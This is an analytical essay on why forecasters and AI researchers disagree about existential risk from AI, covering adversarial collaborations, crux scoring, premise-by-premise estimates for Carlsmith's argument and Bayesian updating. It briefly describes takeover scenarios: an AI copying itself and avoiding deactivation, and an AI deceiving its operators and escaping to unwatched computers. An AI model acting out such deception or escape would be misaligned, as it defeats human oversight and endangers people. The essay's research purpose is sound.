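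The organisers recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put that chance above 10%. The search for these participants started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

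Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The sceptics had a reading list on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

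After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but argument accounted for little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned about without joining the study. Only one clearly credited the discussions, and that person had come to give more weight to an AI takeover that leaves humans alive, which falls outside the study's definition.

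Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. Their mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides hadn't engaged with or understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, and they had deeper differences in worldview.

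### Whether the sides understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for doom is theoretical. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the sceptical side. The sceptics could also explain why others worry about unsolved alignment, rapid progress and the pressure on companies to be careless.

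The one mismatch was over the argument that a danger this large deserves caution even if it is improbable, which the sceptics were much more likely to list as a good reason for concern. Someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe doesn't think it is improbable, so they have little need for this argument.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that the disagreement doesn't come from misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" is fairer, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. People can also summarise an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But the gap persisted after 80 hours of engaging with the arguments, so the critics' original complaint, that the sceptics had hardly encountered them, can't explain it.

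### How to score a crux

Perhaps the two sides disagreed about the risk because they expected different things to happen soon. In an imaginary example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ only about how likely the growth is, so by 2030 they will nearly agree. If the real dispute were like this, the study should have found questions whose answers would bring its participants similarly close to agreement.

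Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for such questions. They turned the most promising into 33 forecasts that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

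A good crux has to be reasonably uncertain as well as important. Someone might change her mind completely if aliens landed, but she shouldn't expect to learn much about AI by waiting for them. The study therefore scores a question by how much a person should expect its answer to change her credence. It measures the change from an old credence q to a new credence p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

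KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when the credence stays the same and grows as p moves away from q. If U is an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and C is the crux event, the question's value of information is the average over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

Here P(U|C) is her credence in the catastrophe if C happens. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good score with a made-up question for someone who starts with a 25% credence in the catastrophe. She gives C a 20% chance. If it happens, her credence will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average of these two credences has to equal her present one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%), because anyone who expects evidence to lower her estimate on average should lower it now.

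With logarithms to base 10, the two divergences are about 0.054 and 0.0025, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.244, so the question provides about 5% of the value of certainty. For the median concerned participant, the best question in the set was about that informative. The median sceptic's best question provided nearly 10%, which is like starting with a 1% probability of catastrophe and moving to either 3.37% or 0.41%.

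Someone with a very low estimate should think it unlikely that she will ever raise it much. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will ever reach 1%, because that possibility alone would push the average of her possible future estimates above 0.1%.

A question can also be informative to two people without bringing them together. For this the study uses a second score, the value of discrimination. It measures the disagreement between credences a and b as D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a) and compares the disagreement now with the disagreement to expect later:

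VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

The weight w is the pair's combined probability for C, which the researchers calculate from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means the two should expect to end up closer together, and a negative score means they should expect to end up further apart.

### What the cruxes showed

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. A version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The study gives the figures for a typical pair, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

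| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would widen the gap, because Yael would move much more than Blake, while a no would narrow it only because Yael would worry less. Their combined probability of a yes is about 22%, and their expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a reduction of 1.2 points in the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps in percentage points, weighted by the probability of each answer, gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. By either figure, learning the answer to the best question that 22 people could find in two months would, on average, leave about 95% of the gap in place.

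Even this small expected narrowing of the gap depends on averaging Yael's odds of a yes with Blake's, which are lower. By her own odds alone, Yael expects her forecast to end up, on average, exactly where it is now.

The two groups also treated evidence differently on other questions. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought about it carefully accepted. Such a solution would cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%, as you would expect from someone who never found the theoretical problem convincing.

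For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. These people were superforecasters for the sceptics and five well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group. If at least three of those researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. This question was also the most likely to widen the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change of mind as a sign of new evidence rather than a view to conform to, but they couldn't separate the two explanations.

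The answers to several popular questions would hardly change the views of the median member of either group. These included whether US economic growth averages 4% or more up to 2030, and whether AI writes hit apps and published review articles by itself.

Disagreements about the next few years explain little of the gap, as far as this study could show. It scored questions only one at a time, and several surprises together might explain more, as might a better question. The seven years from 2023 to 2030 were also a small part of the time left until 2100.

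### Near agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation is that the two sides expect different things in the longer run. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every member of the concerned group. But even if such growth happened, the two groups would still be far apart on the risk of catastrophe, with a median of 26% for the concerned group and 0.5% for the sceptics. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a sign of greater danger, four thought it would make no difference, and eight thought it would be a sign of less danger, partly because it might show that people can control powerful AI.

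The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers, at one participant's suggestion, asked about a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The medians were as follows.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
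| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.

Widening the set of harms while keeping the deadline at 2100 cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from more than 160 to less than 5, but increases the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Also extending the period reduces the gap to 10 points.

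Much of the disagreement is about timing. Both the concerned participants and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen. The sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

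The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI halves the population, makes life miserable or kills everyone, so they are not simply optimists. Some said that even their low figures for this century were too high for comfort.

The agreement has limits. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance that none of these harms would happen, a higher chance than at least three quarters of the concerned group gave. Nobody has a track record of forecasting centuries ahead, so two people who both say "about a third" for the year 3023 may share little beyond their uncertainty.

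### Differences that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from disagreements that aren't specific to AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity will die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will go on safely alongside something smarter than they are, given how bad the arrival of humans was for other large mammals.

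A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described how this affects the arithmetic. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, which gives a small chance of extinction. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities, which gives a small chance of survival. Both sides can do the sums correctly, so their answers depend on which outcome they treat as the default.

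The evidence for this fourth explanation is the weakest. The researchers noticed the pattern in forum posts and calls but didn't measure it, and they settled on it partly because the other explanations had fallen short. They also don't know what causes the different habits of thought, though they mention knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives as possibilities. Temperament in James's sense could be one cause, but the study didn't test anyone's personality.

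### Who took part

The organisers' choice of participants probably made the gap look harder to close than it is among experts in general. They picked people from the two ends of the range of opinion and left out the middle, where many AI researchers are. The sceptics had also just been through a tournament full of arguments about AI risk and still gave estimates below 1%, so the organisers were in effect selecting people whom such arguments had already failed to persuade.

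Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists whom the organisers had found largely by referral. Differences between the groups might therefore reflect their forecasting training or social circles rather than their views of AI. Each group also had only eleven people, and when the researchers simulated other samples of that size, they found that the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was mostly due to chance.

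People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate without any disasters. Concerned participants also often said new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some then lowered those estimates a good deal because of the political reaction to GPT-4.

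### Adversaries in other fields

Adversaries in other fields seldom convert each other either, so persistent disagreement about AI doesn't show that people are unusually dogmatic about it. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted scholars from projects on topics such as regret, loss aversion and prejudice, and heard from 29 who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had shifted their views, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side more than their own.

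These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because scholars who gave up halfway didn't respond. Everyone who replied came from a project that had produced a publication or was close to one.

In the AI study, 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates for reasons other than a typo. That share isn't directly comparable with the 34% from the other projects, because it counts even a move from 0.10% to 0.12%, and a psychologist who shifted that little would probably say she hadn't moved. The scholars in the other projects also had the advantage of new evidence, since they typically agreed on a study, ran it and then looked at the results together. The AI participants had mostly arguments, along with a list of questions that nobody could settle before 2030. If only about a third of scholars report a clear change of mind after seeing data they helped to collect, it isn't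 surprising that eight weeks of discussion changed so little.

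## Which steps of the argument the experts dispute

Someone can understand an argument and still reject its conclusion because she thinks one step is wrong. If experts' estimates come from ordinary beliefs about AI, people with low estimates should be able to name the steps they doubt, and people with high estimates should find those steps likely. Researchers have looked for the disputed steps in experts' public statements, and have also asked experts to assign a probability to each step of one written argument.

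### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They covered episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two they couldn't get. The interviews usually last two to three hours, which gives guests time to explain their reasons. The researchers could also compare people who had never debated each other, such as LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes.

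The models summarised each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI, then split the summaries into conclusions and the premises that support them. A model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic did each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final choice. Each premise got one of five labels:

- a fact about the present or past, such as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine;
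- a forecast, such as that superintelligence will emerge gradually;
- a causal claim, such as that making AI systems better also makes them safer;
- a value judgement, such as that human company is preferable to a machine's;
- a definition, such as what counts as science.

About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the guest didn't state. The models supplied these premises on the assumption that the guest meant to be coherent. For instance, Yampolskiy's comparison of permanent safety to bug-free software relies on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely.

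Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these pairs as conclusions that nobody could consistently hold together. For those pairs, the researchers used the models to look for the clashing premises and the root conflicts, which are clashes that don't depend on any other. For example, two engineers might disagree about whether a bridge can carry a lorry because they disagree about the strength of its steel. The disagreement about the steel is the root conflict, and resolving it would also resolve the one about the lorry.

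Guests on a science podcast state many facts, so factual premises would cause many of the conflicts if every type of premise were equally open to dispute. The researchers therefore compared each type's share of root conflicts with its share of all premises in the paired arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
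| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two thirds of the root conflicts are over cause and effect or what will happen. Few are over values, though the method can find such conflicts. Value judgements made up about 30% of the root conflicts in the podcast's arguments about AI companions. One guest cited measurements showing that a chatbot made people feel better. Another didn't contest them but thought human company was worth more.

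The low figure for facts means less than it seems to, because many factual premises are things nobody would dispute, such as the one about perpetual motion. These raise the share of facts among premises without causing any conflict.

The causal disputes are mostly about whether people can control what they build. Twelve speakers described the pessimists' most common mechanism, a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is a product of human design rather than evolution. Koçak and colleagues sum this up as a dispute over whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, or a process whose abilities and failures no one can fully foresee.

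### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The models found seven conflicts between LeCun's argument and Yampolskiy's, three of them roots. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

One underlying disagreement is about how superintelligence will arrive. LeCun expects it to come gradually. He thinks engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, much as they refined the turbojet over decades without first inventing a general theory of safety. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep rewriting themselves, so he thinks no guarantee about them can last. Four of the other disagreements follow from this one, including whether engineers could rely on a built-in rule such as "obey humans".

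The remaining roots of the disagreement are whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people would find countermeasures to AI, as they usually do for new technologies. Yampolskiy argues both points from the premise that there is no second chance after extinction, so they amount to a single dispute over whether people could recover from the worst failures. LeCun thinks they could, because many companies will build AI at once and breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

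The dispute over whether people could recover from AI failures seems the deeper of the two. LeCun's forecast and Yampolskiy's can both be true, since AI could improve slowly for fifty years and rewrite itself throughout. Yampolskiy could therefore accept LeCun's timetable and still argue that control must never fail. Slow progress helps only if people survive the early failures and learn lessons that still apply to later, more capable systems.

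Koçak and colleagues describe the roots as researchable questions, which is partly right. Researchers can test how well today's AIs defend against attacks by other AIs. They can't run that test with a superintelligence, and the two men disagree about whether the results would apply to one.

Another comparison turned up a different kind of dispute, about what sort of claim deserves to be taken seriously at all. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argues that claims about AI doom are unfalsifiable and self-contradictory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of the danger, describes a specific sequence in which an AI deceives its operators, finds a security flaw and escapes to computers that nobody is watching. The researchers acknowledge that their five labels don't capture this dispute well.

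### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

People can reach a view first and find reasons for it afterwards, as a lawyer does when she produces causal claims and forecasts for whichever client hires her. If temperament had set their estimates, LeCun would probably still have talked about turbojets and Yampolskiy about perpetual motion, because, as James pointed out, nobody accepts temperament as a reason. Using models to supply the unstated premises doesn't reveal temperament either, because they add what an argument needs to hold together, and an argument for doom doesn't need the premise that its author has always been anxious.

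Koçak and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out. They say they analyse the reasoning people express, which may differ from the private reasoning behind a speaker's opinions. They make no claim about why speakers argue as they do and don't judge whether the premises are true. So their results can't distinguish an ordinary difference of belief from James's theory.

The results count against a clash of values as the main source of the dispute. A critic could say that guests hide unpopular values, since someone who wouldn't mind machines replacing humanity has good reason not to say so in public. The researchers reply that they had the models look for unstated values too. They add that months of adversarial collaboration, which gave such values every chance to surface, also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models rather than moral conflict.

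The sample is also limited to guests on one show, who include investors and historians as well as AI researchers. Two doctoral students checked the models' work on thirty summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, but they checked only how well the models had extracted the arguments. The later decisions about which premises clash, and which clashes are roots, depend more on judgement.

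### How modest differences multiply

An argument for catastrophe usually has several steps, all of which must hold. The probability that they all hold is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones are true:

P(all six) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step 6 | steps 1 to 5)

Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance gets a final estimate of 0.8⁶, or 26%. Someone who gives each step 40% gets 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. The first person is only twice as confident at each step, but her final estimate is 64 times as high, because 2⁶ is 64. Neither is sure of any step, and if they compared their estimates for just one, they might not notice that they were on opposite sides of the dispute.

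Multiplying the probabilities of each step leads more easily to an extremely low estimate than to an extremely high one. Reaching LeCun's 0.01% would require an average of about 22% on each of six steps, which means doubting the steps but not dismissing them. Reaching Yampolskiy's 99% would require 99.8% on every step. People with estimates that high usually structure their argument differently. Yampolskiy's, for example, has few steps once superintelligence exists.

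### Six premises and the people who reviewed them

The best-known argument of this kind is Joseph Carlsmith's. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote it while he was at Open Philanthropy. It is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research and military strategy. These systems also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what they would gain from having power. He gave each premise a probability, on the assumption that the ones before it are true. By 2070:

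1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
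6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy asked other people, mostly AI safety researchers or philosophers, to read a draft and give their own probabilities. The form they filled in, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked only for rough subjective probabilities and stated that its definitions of the claims were imprecise. These nine reviewers gave a figure for every premise.

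| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Serious failures | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
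| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

All of them had just read the same report, so unfamiliarity with the argument can't explain the spread. They also disagree about particular steps, rather than dividing into people who accept the argument and people who reject it. The engineer, for instance, was more confident than Kokotajlo about the first and third premises but thought warning signs would let people fix problems before those problems caused great damage.

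The differences between Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's estimates compound over the six premises. Kokotajlo's estimate is higher for every premise, though always less than five times as high. His estimates multiply to 44% and Aschenbrenner's to 0.5%, a ratio of 84. On a logarithmic scale, where ratios add up, the fifth premise accounts for about 35% of the gap, the first for about 25%, and the other four for the remaining 40%.

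Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo differed over the fifth premise for reasons that resemble LeCun's and Yampolskiy's. Aschenbrenner (2021) thought people could correct misaligned AIs fairly easily, with help from rival AIs and from control over computing power. He compared such an AI to China, which he described as a very misaligned agent that competition keeps in check, despite the brainpower of its 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Kokotajlo doubted that people would get suitable warnings before it was too late, or respond well if they did. Their disagreement over the first premise may not have lasted, because Aschenbrenner later wrote the near-future scenario that Field gave to his respondents.

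Thorstad's very low estimate comes mostly from two probabilities close to zero, those for the third and fifth premises. He wanted a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he was sceptical that humanity would lose power permanently. Replacing both figures with Carlsmith's 40% would raise his estimate from about one in 4.5 million to 0.7%, so someone who wanted to change his mind should concentrate on those two premises. No single premise mattered so much in Aschenbrenner's 2021 estimate.

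Superforecasters later assessed the same six premises. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives their medians as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, with an overall estimate of 1%. They were more confident than Carlsmith had been about the first three premises, whose combined probability was twice his, and much less confident about the last three, whose combined probability was about 50 times lower. So the median superforecaster expected powerful AI by 2070 and thought alignment was more likely than not to be hard, but expected people to contain the failures.

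The superforecasters gave the last premise 40%, while Carlsmith gave it 95%. The premise assumes that humanity has already permanently lost power to machines, so there is little left to forecast, and Carlsmith regards it as substantially a matter of philosophy or ethics. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because he thought the machines' values might turn out better than ours. Values therefore affect these estimates, but replacing Carlsmith's figure with the superforecasters' lowers the overall probability by a factor of only 2.4.

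At least two reviewers don't seem to have started from a gut feeling about the overall probability and adjusted the steps to fit. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4% and said he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, well short of the 65% he gave overall. Temperament could still have influenced each answer more subtly. The reviewers are a poor sample of AI experts, because few were mainstream machine learning researchers.

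### Whether multiplying gives too low an answer

Several reviewers thought the method itself pushes estimates down, a problem known as the multi-stage fallacy. One reason is that people find it hard to judge a late step as if all the earlier ones had come true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of six steps has a 90% chance if it is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But the true chance that all six happen is about 27%, because they tend to happen together. If the first three steps have come true, the world is almost certainly careless, and each later step has close to a 90% chance.

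People also dislike giving extreme probabilities. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that anyone can add practically certain steps to an argument. If people modestly give each one only 99%, ten of them reduce the final probability to about 90% of what it was. A catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't quite fit his six premises.

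Soares also objects to the direction of the argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the 5% estimate much too low. He thinks it is more natural to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. The adversarial collaboration was also divided over which outcome to treat as the default. Using only three steps, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly complained that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster, which he thought was far too confident.

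Carlsmith agreed that the fallacy was a real concern, but replied in the same discussion that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate conditions it depends on. A vivid story about a machine takeover may seem likely until someone counts those conditions. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms.

The limited evidence suggests that the bias is real but too small to matter much here. The superforecasters' overall 1% is about five times the product of their medians, though that product isn't any one person's estimate. Kokotajlo's overall figure was 1.5 times his product, and Garfinkel's guess was perhaps five times his own product. These factors are small compared with the 84-fold gap between Kokotajlo's answers and Aschenbrenner's. The nine reviewers in the table also answered the same six questions, so a bias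 that lowers everyone's total can't explain why their totals differ, unless it affects some people far more than others.

### Normal technology and AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland later wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Thomas Larsen and others. In its scenario, AI progress accelerates sharply once AIs take over AI research, and superintelligence soon follows. In the same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human control.

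Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between an increase in AI's abilities and an effect on society. They argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so regulators, companies and users all have chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that was brilliant at chemistry would still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial.

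The two sides have since worked out where they agree. In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, they and their co-authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. All five signatories from the two camps agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it won't be normal if people build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should rely on it as the only defence, and that a secret, rapid increase in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

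This much agreement rules out some explanations of their dispute, such as that Narayanan and Kapoor are complacent about alignment. The two camps do differ about timing. In the statement, the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The dispute over dates reflects a disagreement about whether strong AGI could be built in a laboratory alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think it couldn't, because an AI would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. *AI 2027* expects automated research to get round most such limits. The two sides also disagree about safety measures other than alignment, such as restricting what an AI can access. *AI 2027* accepts that these can work on weaker systems but expects them to fail as AIs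 become increasingly superhuman.

A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan had changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and say they take recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, seriously. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They put many heads of AI companies in the first group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both assume that AI's abilities determine what will happen.

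Their central causal claim is still that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will. They had already conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI automated AI research.

Two premises now account for most of the disagreement between the camps. One is that success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between the two. In a test they ran in 2026, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve. *AI 2027* accepts that high test scores exaggerate how useful AI is in practice, but it considers the gap smaller and counts some research benchmarks as important evidence. Better tests could resolve much of this disagreement.

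The other premise is that AI able to do such research would quickly overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. A small forecasting study suggests that it will be harder to settle. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they were asked to suppose that AIs could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap between the groups disappeared.

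The same people remained far apart on what would happen next. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap didn't close. The experts generally assumed that such a speed-up would mean AGI had arrived and would transform the economy. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to get in the way, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The exact medians aren't reliable, because there were only 18 people and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, but the disagreement begins at the same step as it did for Carlsmith's superforecasters, the step from AI's capabilities to its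 effects on the world.

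## How people with the same evidence can stay apart

Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence about AI and still reach very different conclusions. They may have started from different priors, or they may disagree about what the evidence means. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a credence given new evidence, shows how both can happen.

### Equal evidence, unequal results

The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

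new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a new AI model does badly in a safety test, and everyone agrees that the chance of this result was 50% if AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 10% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 5. These figures are invented, but the starting credences of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants are the two groups' final medians in the adversarial collaboration.

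The sceptic's odds of about 0.0012 become 0.006, a probability of 0.6%. The concerned person's odds of 0.25 become 1.25, or 56%.

Counting cases gives the same answers. Of 10,000 possible futures, the sceptic thinks 12 end in catastrophe. The bad result turns up in 6 of those and in about 999 of the others, so about 0.6% of the futures with a bad result end in catastrophe. The concerned person thinks 2,000 futures end in catastrophe. The bad result turns up in 1,000 of those and in 800 of the others, so about 56% of the futures with a bad result end in catastrophe.

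The gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 55. Both people multiplied their odds by 5, though the sceptic may seem to have barely reacted. Reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio of one fifth would instead take them to 0.02% and 5%, and they would seem to be converging. In both cases the concerned person's odds are still 208 times the sceptic's.

The sceptic would therefore need evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 208 to reach 20%, where the concerned person began. Rosenberg and colleagues found that even two deadly AI disasters by 2030 would move the median sceptic only from 0.1% to 1.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 13.

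If independent bad results keep coming, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, the two people eventually agree, but only after moving much further apart.

| Bad results | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 56% | 55 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 86% | 83 |
| 3 | 13% | 97% | 84 |
| 4 | 43% | 99.4% | 56 |
| 5 | 79% | 99.9% | 21 |
| 6 | 95% | 99.97% | 5 |

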